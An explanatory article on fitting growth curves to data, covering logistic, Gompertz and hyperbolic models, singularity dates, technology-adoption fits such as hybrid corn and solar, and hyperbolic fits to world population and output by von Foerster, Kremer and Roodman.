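# Testing growth-curve data for a plateau or accelerating feedback

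## Saturating and self-reinforcing growth in one equation

Growth-curve analysis fits a mathematical curve to a series of past measurements, such as the number of households with a telephone or the size of the world economy, to describe how the series has grown and judge where it is heading. Forecasters use it most often when a series has risen steeply. The series may then level off because something limits it, continue as before, or speed up because growth supplies the means of further growth. Scholars have disagreed about which outcome to expect for population and economic output since at least 1960, and the dispute now extends to artificial intelligence because AI systems might help build their successors.

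A quantity's growth rate is its proportional increase per unit of time. A town of 10,000 that gains 300 people in a year has a growth rate of 3% a year, and so does a city of a million that gains 30,000. The standard growth curves differ in how this rate changes as the quantity grows.

Under exponential growth, the proportional growth rate stays the same. Savings at a fixed 3% annual interest grow exponentially because the interest payment gets bigger each year but is always 3% of the balance.

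In logistic growth, the relative growth rate falls linearly as the quantity nears a fixed ceiling. Yeast in a brewer's vat multiplies fast while sugar is plentiful and slows as the sugar runs out, so a graph of the yeast over time is S-shaped. Tsoularis (2001), in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, traces the curve to Pierre-François Verhulst's 1838 work and notes that it fits yeast measurements from 1913 well.

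Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as a power of the quantity, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite time. A coin spun on a table behaves this way near the end. It tips over and rolls on its rim, and as it loses energy and sinks flatter, its point of contact with the table circles faster. The rattle speeds up, then stops abruptly. Thorne, Zareei and colleagues (2026) studied this motion with high-speed cameras in *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk*. A heavy steel disk sold as a toy can move this way for 150 seconds and pass 100 circuits a second before it stops.

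### The equation

A single equation contains all of these curves:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)·(1 − y/K)

Here y is the level of the quantity, t is time, dy/dt is the absolute increase per unit of time, and s is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s·y^B·(1 − y/K)

Ignoring the ceiling, the quantity's growth rate is proportional to its level raised to the power B, the feedback exponent. The ceiling, K, is the level at which growth stops. If there is no ceiling, K is infinite and the bracket equals 1. The equation is a special case of a more general one from biology. According to Tsoularis, Blumberg published the general equation in 1968 because he found the plain logistic curve too rigid.

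The table below shows the curve that each combination of B and K produces. The growth rates are worked examples. In them, s is chosen so that every curve grows at 9% or 10% a year when the level is 10, and K is 100 in the curves that have one.

| Curve | B | K | Rate at level 1 | Rate at level 10 | Rate at level 50 | Rate at level 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | infinite | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
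| Logistic | 0 | 100 | 9.9% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | infinite | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Accelerating, then saturating | 1 | 100 | 1% | 9% | 25% | 9% |

The current level and growth rate alone are not enough to distinguish these curves at level 10. The record from level 1 onwards would help estimate B, because the growth rate has either risen about tenfold or hardly changed. It would help much less in estimating K, because up to level 10 a curve with a ceiling at 100 differs from one with no ceiling by about one percentage point of growth. This is part of why early estimates of a ceiling are so unreliable.

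### The singularity date

To solve the hyperbolic case, drop the ceiling, so that dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), and collect the terms in y on one side:

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt

Integrating from a starting level y₀ at time zero gives

y^−B = y₀^−B − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t_c = y₀^−B / (s·B)

When B is positive, the left-hand side can only be zero if y is infinite, so t_c is the singularity date, when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the same solution in terms of the time remaining, y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B). This form makes the runaway growth easier to see, because as t approaches t_c, the expression in the outer brackets approaches zero and its negative power grows without bound.

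Since s·y₀^B is the initial growth rate, the time to the singularity is 1/(B × initial growth rate). A quantity that starts growing at 2% a year with B = 1 reaches the singularity in 50 years. It doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, again after another 6.25, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before year 50. With B = 0.5, it reaches the singularity in 100 years. Under exponential growth at 2% a year, every doubling takes about 35 years.

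Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any positive power of the level, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. But the size of B matters as well as its sign. At 2% growth and B = 0.01, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and the curve is exponential for practical purposes over any period a forecaster cares about.

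Not every accelerating curve has a singularity. Superexponential growth is growth at a rising rate, and hyperbolic growth is one form of it. Roodman describes a 1988 model by Lee in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Logarithms rise so slowly that the model's solutions can grow ever faster without reaching infinity in finite time.

Nothing measurable becomes infinite, so a singularity date needs interpreting. For the spinning disk, whose final motion was filmed, Thorne and colleagues extrapolated the collapse time from the last tenth of a second. It typically fell about 3 milliseconds before the last movement they could track. They think the disk had lost contact with the table in that interval. If so, the singularity date was a very good estimate of when the power law would stop applying. Johansen and Sornette likewise read singularities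 in general as idealisations that signal a change of regime. Roodman allows a looser reading for world output. The extrapolation may be right about direction, with output rising enormously but not infinitely, or the system may break down. Under either interpretation, the fitted date is not a forecast of infinity. That includes 13 November 2026, the date that von Foerster and two colleagues derived in 1960 from world population.

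### Plotting growth rate against level

The simplest way to look for these patterns in data is to calculate the growth rate between each pair of successive observations and plot it against the level at the start of the interval. The plot is a flat line for exponential growth, a falling line for logistic growth, and a rising line for hyperbolic growth. This method requires no curve fitting and no initial guess for K or the singularity date.

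On this plot, a logistic curve gives a straight line that, if extended, meets the vertical axis at s and the horizontal axis at K. A hyperbolic curve gives a straight line only if B = 1. The line flattens as it rises if B is below 1 and steepens if B is above 1. With logarithmic scales on both axes, it is straight for any B, and its slope is B.

A falling line that bends suggests some other kind of saturation. On the Gompertz curve, one of the alternatives Tsoularis reviews, the growth rate falls with the logarithm of the level. This moves the inflection point, where the absolute increase per unit of time peaks, from half the ceiling on a logistic curve to about 37% of the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling by doubling the level at which the yearly increase peaks therefore assumes a logistic curve, and the estimate will be too low if the curve is Gompertz.

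*Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) treats the general case in which the growth rate is a constant plus a multiple of the level. If the multiple is positive, the growth rate plotted against the level is a rising straight line, and the quantity goes to infinity at a fixed date, but the growth is strictly hyperbolic only if the constant is zero. A quantity can have a steady background growth rate as well as feedback, and a fit that omits the background rate will attribute some of it to B.

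Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, drew this plot for the human population over a million years. In his data, the growth rate is 0.06% a year at 170 million people (year 1), 0.6% at 900 million (1800) and 2.0% at 3 billion (1960), then falls to 1.8% at 4.5 billion (1980). The points scatter considerably during the rise, and the rate is negative for the century of the Black Death. Kremer contrasted the rising pattern with two patterns from biology. Animal populations with unlimited food grow at a rate unrelated to their size, while the growth rate of constrained populations falls as they grow.

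The cause cannot be read from the plot, and the disk shows how hard it can be to find even in a laboratory. The disk's tilt shrinks as a power of the time remaining. Earlier experimenters had measured that power at one half or two thirds, which corresponds to B = 4 or B = 3 for the frequency of the rattle. Air drag in the thin layer beneath the disk should give a power of four ninths, or B = 4.5, which is too close to one half to distinguish easily by experiment. Thorne and colleagues measured 0.46, give or take 0.04, which fits both four ninths and one half. They concluded that air drag was the cause after varying the mass of the disk, pumping out most of the air, and replacing the disk with a ring, which had no middle for the air to drag on. They also found that rolling friction governed the earlier part of the motion, so the exponent changed as the disk approached the singularity.

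### Feedback and ceilings are separate questions

Logistic growth and hyperbolic growth both involve positive feedback. Suppose that owners of a new kind of phone persuade others to buy one, and that each owner would win over s new buyers a year if nobody else had the phone yet. If y people own the phone and K eventually will, only a share 1 − y/K of the people they talk to are still without one, so the number of new owners per year is s·y·(1 − y/K), which is the logistic equation. Early on, each increase in ownership makes the next one larger, because more owners are persuading others to buy.

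The feedback in this example acts on the absolute increase. A positive B is a stronger condition, in which a higher level raises the proportional rate. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) uses "positive feedback" in the stronger sense, for a population whose growth rate rises with its size, and treats the ceiling in the logistic equation as negative feedback on the same rate. Specifying whether "feedback" acts on the absolute increase or the proportional rate avoids much confusion.

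Roodman, following von Foerster and his colleagues, uses a thought experiment to distinguish exponential growth from growth with B = 1. If two isolated populations of equal size each grow at 2% a year, their total also grows at 2%. Exponential growth therefore requires no interaction between the members of a population beyond whatever produces the 2%. If B = 1 and the two populations merge, the growth rate becomes 4%, and some interaction, such as people in one half copying innovations made in the other, has to account for the difference.

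A positive B is also compatible with a ceiling, as the last row of the table shows. With B = 1 and a ceiling of 100, a quantity that starts at level 1 takes about 92 years to reach level 10. A hyperbolic curve with the same s takes 90 years, so the two are nearly indistinguishable for most of a century. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite ten years after reaching level 10, while the curve with a ceiling climbs from 10 to 90 in about 13 years and then flattens out. For any B, the growth rate peaks at B/(1+B) of the ceiling, and the inflection point comes at (1+B)/(2+B) of it, by Tsoularis's formula for the Blumberg equation. In this example, those levels are 50 and about 67. Between them, the growth rate is falling while the absolute increase per year is still rising, so analysts can correctly report either a slowdown or an acceleration from the same data.

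Ecologists call the early part of such curves the Allee effect, in which the growth rate per individual rises with population size or density when numbers are low. *How Hives Collapse* models a honey-bee colony in which net growth per bee first rises with colony size and later falls, reaching zero at the size where deaths overtake recruitment. The typical formula for an Allee effect, as given in *A population facing climate change* (2009), includes a threshold below which the population shrinks. If that threshold is zero, the formula becomes the equation above with B = 1. Fadai and Simpson (2020), in *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family*, use "weak Allee effect" for any growth that departs from the logistic pattern without adding a new resting point, so that the population still ends at the same K. Physicists have built the same combination. *Oscillatory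 Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* contains an equation that, like the logistic, includes a pull toward a finite level, but combines it with faster-than-exponential growth instead of exponential growth.

Whether there is feedback now and whether there is a ceiling are therefore separate questions. A rising growth rate is evidence that B is positive over the range observed, but not that K is infinite. The argument that physical limits must stop growth is a reason to believe K is finite, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or whether growth will speed up first. A falling growth rate doesn't show that feedback was never there, either. In the table's last row, B is 1 throughout, including at level 90, where the growth rate is down to 9% and dropping.

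Saturating and self-reinforcing growth are easiest to separate when K is fixed, but in human affairs K may change. Johansen and Sornette start from a logistic equation in which this ceiling depends on the population, since more people bring more farming, medicine and technology, which raise the number the earth can support. If the ceiling rises more than proportionally with the population, the limiting term soon becomes negligible and the equation turns into the hyperbolic one. All the feedback then comes from the rising ceiling. A K estimated from such a population's past would describe the limit under the technology of the time, and would be out of date as soon as the technology improved.

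## Logistic curves fitted to the adoption of technologies

Ceilings are easiest to understand in the adoption of a technology, because only a limited number of farms, households or factories can adopt it. Economists have fitted logistic curves to adoption since at least the 1950s, and later studies often return to hybrid corn. Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding separate lines of corn for several generations and then crossing them. The hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Commercial sales grew rapidly in the 1930s, and in Iowa hybrids went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

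### Fitting the curve to hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to each of 31 American states and 132 smaller districts to find out why some areas switched earlier, faster or more completely than others. He measured adoption as the percentage of all corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. A count of farmers would have given an earlier curve, because almost no farmer planted his whole acreage with hybrids the first time he tried them (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*).

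He then chose a ceiling for each area by plotting the percentages on logistic graph paper and trying different ceilings until the points looked roughly straight. The graph paper's vertical scale turns a logistic curve into a straight line if the ceiling is right.

With the ceiling settled, the remaining work is to fit a straight line. The logistic curve is

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

where P is the percentage in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed (the s of the growth equation), and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Rearranging gives

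ln(P / (K − P)) = a + b·t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the adoption achieved so far divided by the adoption still to come. Plotted against time, it is a straight line with slope b that crosses zero at the midpoint, when P is half of K. Griliches fitted the line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. He left out observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling because they are prone to very large percentage errors. A rise from 50% to 51% of the ceiling adds 0.04 to the logarithm, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7.

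The two Iowa figures are enough to fit the curve by hand. With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm is ln(6/94) = −2.75 in 1935 and ln(90/10) = 2.20 in 1940. It rises by 4.95 in five years, so b is 0.99, and it crosses zero 2.8 years after the first observation. Griliches used more years and got 1.02. The table gives his estimates for four states, along with midpoints and durations calculated from his figures.

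| State | Ceiling (K) | Speed (b) | Reaches 10% of ceiling | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 100% | 1.02 | 1936 | 1938 | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 91% | 0.69 | 1936 | 1940 | 6.4 |
| Kentucky | 90% | 0.59 | 1940 | 1944 | 7.4 |
| Alabama | 80% | 0.51 | 1948 | 1952 | 8.6 |

A computer can also estimate K, a and b together by fitting the curve directly to the percentages. This removes the need to judge by eye, but early estimates of K remain unreliable.

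Griliches tried to explain the three numbers for each area. Hybrids had about the same percentage advantage everywhere, so they added the most bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farmers there switched fastest. Alabama started late because each region needed its own hybrids, and good ones for the South appeared only in the middle of the 1940s. Someone looking at Alabama's curve alone could easily conclude that its farmers were slow to accept hybrids, when in fact they had no suitable seed to buy.

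The fits were close, with an r² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.99 for every state. But each state had only 6 to 16 yearly observations, and Griliches warned that r² measured the fit of the transformed line, without the observations he had dropped. He chose the logistic over the cumulative normal curve, which is almost identical over the usual range, because it was simpler to fit. He regarded the fitted curves as a way to summarize the data, only somewhat more sophisticated than an average. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, similarly argues that S-curves are empirical regularities and should not be treated as causal mechanisms or universal laws.

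### Why a share levels off

A share cannot exceed 100%. Griliches gave this as a reason to expect an S-shape, since the percentage has to start near zero and end at or below 100, and an S is the simplest reasonable path between the two. Once hybrids covered most of Iowa's acreage, the curve had to flatten. The speed and midpoint of the fitted curve are findings, but the 100% ceiling is an assumption that comes with the measure.

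A ceiling below 100% is closer to being a finding, but only a provisional one. In 1960 Griliches wrote that the ceilings would change with better hybrids, better markets for corn and large changes in acreage. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt and along its northern and eastern fringes. If that area includes Wisconsin and Michigan, his fitted ceilings of 91% and 90% for those states were already too low. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at roughly 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

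A technology can also keep improving after its share levels off. Breeders kept replacing their hybrids with better ones, but a farmer who switched from an old hybrid to a new one left Iowa's share at 100%. Yields, output and the quality of the technology can therefore follow any path while adoption is at a plateau.

### Substitution and imitation

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, made the 100% ceiling an explicit assumption. Their model treats a new technology as a replacement for an old one that does the same job, and supposes that a replacement which has got as far as a few per cent will run to completion. If f is the new technology's share of the combined total, then

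ln(f / (1 − f)) = 2α·(t − t₀)

where α sets the speed and t₀ is the date at which the new technology has half the total. This is Griliches's straight line with K fixed at 1. Fisher and Pry applied it to 17 substitutions and summarised each by its takeover time, the years from 10% to 90%, which equals 2.2/α. Detergents took over from soap in the United States in about 9 years. For synthetic and natural rubber the fitted takeover time was 58 years.

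Fixing the ceiling leaves only two numbers to estimate, which makes the line much steadier. But the model then cannot represent a substitution that stalls, or a third technology that displaces the second. In one of Fisher and Pry's pairs, open-hearth steelmaking replaced the Bessemer process, and in another, oxygen furnaces replaced open-hearth steelmaking, so its share of all steel rose and then fell.

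Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, had proposed a model in 1969 that derives the S-shape from the behaviour of buyers. Some adopt a product spontaneously and others imitate those who already have it:

dS/dt = (p + q·S/N)·(N − S)

Here S is the number of people who have bought so far, N is the number who eventually will, p is the rate of spontaneous adoption and q is the strength of imitation. When p = 0, this is the logistic equation. A positive p lets adoption start from zero, whereas logistic growth requires at least one existing owner to imitate.

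Multiplying out the brackets gives the yearly number of new buyers as a constant, plus a multiple of cumulative sales S, minus a multiple of S². Bass regressed yearly sales on S and S² for eleven consumer durables and calculated p, q and N from the three coefficients. For room air conditioners he estimated p at about 0.01, q at about 0.42 and N at about 17 million buyers. Sales in the model peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which is between eight and nine years for air conditioners.

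N is estimated, unlike Fisher and Pry's ceiling, but the estimate depends on what the sales figures count. Bass modelled first purchases, which must eventually run out. An article in Communications of the ACM fits his curve to Tesla's cumulative car sales from 2008 to 2020. This assumes that yearly sales will fall to zero as cumulative sales level off at N, which is a strong assumption for a company whose customers replace their cars.

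### Curves with a longer second half

The logistic curve is symmetric, so the climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50% to 90%. On the Gompertz curve, which slows earlier, the second climb takes longer. Its equation is

P = K·e^(−e^−(a + b·t))

and the transformation that straightens it is −ln(−ln(P/K)) = a + b·t. Suppose that two technologies both take ten years to go from 10% to 90% of their ceilings. On a logistic curve each half of the journey takes 5 years. On a Gompertz curve the first half takes 3.9 years and the second 6.1. If yearly additions peak when 20% of households own a device, the ceiling is 40% on a logistic curve and about 54% on a Gompertz curve.

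Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the evidence on choosing a model and concluded that none is best for every process, although simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 historical adoption series and found them systematically asymmetric. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a flexible S-curve with an additional parameter for asymmetry, fitted them best. Wagenvoort set that parameter to about two thirds for every technology, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate it from a short series, which may be why the curve avoided the usual disadvantage of more complex models.

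### Shares of users and amounts of use

All of these models work best when the measure is a count or share of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, asked what happens when the measure also includes how much each adopter uses the technology. They compiled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. For example, they measured credit and debit card use by transactions per person instead of the share of people with a card.

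Use per person is the share of people who use a technology multiplied by the average use per user. The share cannot exceed 100%, but use per user has no such limit. If every household owns one computer and then buys two more, the number of computers triples while the share of households with a computer stays at 100%. Similarly, people who already fly can fly more kilometres without raising the share of people who fly. In the same data, the share of farmland under modern crop varieties, which cannot exceed 100%, did roughly follow an S-curve.

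Comin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs and counted the pairs that the curve described poorly.

| Reason for rejecting the logistic curve | Pairs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The data have too little curvature to fit one | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| The fitted curve falls, without an obvious replacement technology | 462 | 1,781 |
| The curve implies an impossibly early start | 224 | 2,005 |
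| The curve implies an implausibly late start | 331 | 2,336 |
| The ceiling keeps growing | 1,171 | 3,507 |

The total comes to 62% of the pairs. Some of the failures are obvious. In 210 cases the fitted curve reached 1% of its ceiling before anyone had invented the technology, and in another 14, involving technologies without a known invention date, it did so before 1000 BC. This tends to happen when adoption has been slowing since the start of the record, as with televisions in Sweden. The fitting procedure then matches the steep opening years to the middle of an S and adds a long, slow start that isn't in the data. The fit for cars in Tanzania failed because the number of cars grew more slowly than the population, so cars per person fell.

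The last row of the table rests on judgement about the technologies, not on failed fits. Comin and colleagues looked at plots, decided which technologies clearly had a moving ceiling, among them electricity, telephones, cars and air travel, and rejected every remaining pair for those technologies. Without that row, the failure rate is 41%. The decision is sensible, but technology use that is still rising today could level off later. A failed logistic curve also does not show accelerating feedback, because flat, falling and steadily rising series fail too.

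Checking goodness of fit would have revealed almost none of this. Of the pairs for which the procedure produced a curve, 92% had an r² above 0.90. Any two series that both trend upwards will have a high r².

### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

Solar power has the best-known series of mistaken plateau forecasts. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes the yearly *World Energy Outlook*, projected 244 GW for 2030, an average of about 10 GW of new capacity a year. Capacity passed 244 GW in 2016 and was about 1,860 GW by the end of 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The roughly 450 GW added in 2024 was nearly double the total the IEA had projected for 2030.

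Successive editions of the *Outlook* repeated the mistake. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about premature forecasts of saturation, describes a chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra that compares their projections with actual installations. Each edition showed yearly additions levelling off or falling, but actual additions kept rising. A logistic curve produces constant yearly additions around its inflection point, so each one in effect put that point at about its own publication date. RMI's *Harnessing the Power of S-Curves* describes similar underestimates of wind power and batteries.

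The IEA derived its projections from an energy model and assumptions about government policy, so they show how easily forecasters expect a plateau but are not a direct test of logistic fitting. The essay also simplifies by describing solar as growing at the same rate every year. Capacity grew by about 75% in 2010 and about 32% in 2024, so the growth rate fell, as it would on a curve with a ceiling. Over the same period, yearly additions rose from about 17 GW to about 450 GW. A forecaster could have been right that percentage growth was slowing and still have put the ceiling far too low.

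Wagenvoort found that standard methods of fitting curves tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover 30% of the full curve. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues tried to build a method that avoids this error, using 120 historical adoption series, from canals to mobile phones. They forecast the later part of each series from the earlier part alone and compared the forecast with what had happened. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level and the forecast ran decades ahead.

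For solar, their median forecast for 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. Their 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 PWh, a 16-fold range. For wind, it runs from 4 to 17 PWh. They conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the IEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are too low for solar.

Wagenvoort's test included only technologies with a complete S-curve on record and left out the years in which old technologies declined. The measured accuracy therefore applies only to technologies that leveled off, and a forecaster in 2026 who relies on it has to assume that solar will too. Comin and colleagues started from every technology they could find records for, which helps to explain why they found much less regularity.

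Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, doubt that S-curves suit solar and wind. In national data, they found that growth was erratic at first, then took off and accelerated briefly. The acceleration ended when the technology supplied only around 3% of a country's electricity. Growth then continued fairly steadily for a long time, with bursts and pauses, and was generally slower than its first peak of about 0.7 percentage points a year. When they forecast past years from earlier data, measures based on these phases did better than the parameters of fitted S-curves.

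The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one forecasts the world's total output and the other describes shares of national electricity supply. Countries take off in different years, so the world total can keep accelerating after growth in the early adopters has steadied. Griliches encountered a version of this problem with his corn districts. The sum of several logistic curves is not usually logistic, and a state's total follows a logistic curve closely only if its districts develop in similar ways.

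## Hyperbolic curves fitted to population and world output

Population and world output are amounts, not shares, so they have no maximum by definition. Over thousands of years, the growth rates of both have risen with their levels. Researchers disagree about whether the rates rose smoothly, as hyperbolic growth requires, or in a few jumps.

### The 1960 population curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. They argued that most species compete for food and space as their numbers rise, which slows their growth and produces a logistic curve. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, and their least-squares fit was

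N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The power in this formula is 1/B, so the feedback exponent is about 1.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

The singularity date of 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Roodman suspects that the group chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two numbers around it. This would have mattered little, because the published error range was 5.5 years either way.

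That range covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve. It assumes that population would keep following the same formula, as does the group's claim that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. The formula also fails far enough into the past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, but the highest estimate the group cited for the age of the universe was 24 billion years.

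A larger power can also offset a later singularity date. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve themselves, notes that a date around 2100 with a power of 1.17 looks reasonable too. Judging a fit by eye is less strict than least squares, but the example shows that curves can look similar over the past and still diverge widely in the future.

### When population left the curve

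The table compares the formula with population estimates. The first four estimates are from Kremer and the last two are from the United Nations. The latest UN figure is cited from HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

| Year | Fitted curve | Estimated population | Estimate relative to curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million | +78% |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million | +8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | +7% |
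| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | +13% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | −11% |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion | −87% |

For three decades after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and population fell behind it from about 1993. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994.

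The growth rate fell below the curve's rate much earlier. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or 1.7% in 1968 and 2.1% in 1980. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and slowed to 1.8% by 1980, dropping below the formula's rate at some point in the 1970s. The population was already above the curve by then and stayed above it until the 1990s, so comparing growth rates could have revealed the departure more than a decade before comparing totals.

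The failure refutes the assumption that population growth would keep rising in proportion to population, but it doesn't rule out earlier feedback. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted by Tiroler Tageszeitung, says that the model fits remarkably well from 1600 to the middle of the 20th century, and that the fit may reflect a real process in which more people produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. But the growth came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children died, further falls in mortality could add little growth, and parents began to want fewer children.

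Von Foerster and colleagues made their forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and they recommended roughly halving the birth rate. The rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The UN now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports. The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by Tiroler Tageszeitung, warns against the opposite mistake of treating today's low birth rates as permanent.

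Falling birth rates also do not settle whether a larger economy still produces ideas faster. Before the 20th century, new technology mostly led to more people, so population was a fair measure of technology too. Since then, new technology has increasingly led to higher incomes.

### From people to ideas to more people

Kremer's 1993 paper explained why the growth rate might rise with population. Suppose that output depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

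output = A·P^a

Here a is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less output. Output per person is A·P^(a−1). Kremer assumed that for most of history people had more children whenever their income rose above subsistence, which pushed it back down. If output per person stays constant, population has to grow at 1/(1 − a) times the growth rate of technology. If a is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

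Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result. One farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop others from using it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, and the growth rate of technology is g·P, where g is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of population = g·P / (1 − a)

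This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. If new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, B is lower.

To test this, Kremer regressed the population growth rate between successive dates on the population at the start of each interval. Using data through 1960 and letting B vary, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. The estimate is about 11 standard errors above zero and about two above 1.

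Two of his data points are enough to reproduce the slope. Between year 1 and 1960, the growth rate rose 33-fold while the population rose 18-fold, and ln(33.3)/ln(17.6) is 1.22. The match with the full regression is partly luck, and the two points would give the same slope whether growth had sped up gradually or had jumped once around 1800.

Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve, by comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans restored contact after 1500, technology and population density were highest in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The small population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. His theory predicts this order because larger landmasses had started with more people. With only five cases, though, it is hard to rule out other advantages of large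 landmasses, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate.

### Random shocks inside the equation

Kremer's regression treats each interval's growth as the amount the equation predicts plus a random error. Roodman objected that this ignores how a shock affects later growth. If B is above zero, a plague that reduces output also reduces the growth rate, so the world falls further behind where it would have been. With B = 0.55, halving output lengthens the time to the singularity by 46%.

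Roodman therefore put the shocks in the growth equation itself:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is world output, the term with s is the feedback, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets its size. Roodman chose this form because it allows an exact formula for the probability of every future level of output. He warns that the choice may misstate how random history has been.

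He fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed series most probable, calculating the probability of each observation from the one before. This method handles uneven gaps well, and in his series the first two observations are 5,000 years apart while the last two are nine years apart. When he tried both methods on artificial histories generated by his own model, estimates from Kremer's kind of regression were more than twice as spread out as those from maximum likelihood, but on average only about 0.02 too high. Kremer's method is therefore noisy but not badly biased, provided growth is hyperbolic.

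For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median singularity date is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date. Under the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, which is meaningful only if the model is right.

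He varied the data to see how far the results depended on them:

| Data | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early output scaled down by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early output scaled up by up to 170% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Starting a million years ago | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Starting a million years ago, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
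| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays well above zero throughout. Its lowest value is 0.43, for data since 10,000 BCE with yearly observations after 1950. The estimated date of the singularity is less stable. It is 2031 with data to 2000 and 2047 with data to 2019. The later estimate reflects slower output growth between 2000 and 2019 than the earlier fit implied.

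The starting point also affects whether the model predicts takeoff. When Roodman started the fitted model with the tiny output of a million years ago, there was a 97.8% chance that growth would never take off. When he fitted it to data from 10,000 BCE onward, takeoff was almost certain. He thinks a single equation may not be able to describe both the long near-stagnation before farming and the growth since. Human language may have changed the process by letting ideas spread faster than people.

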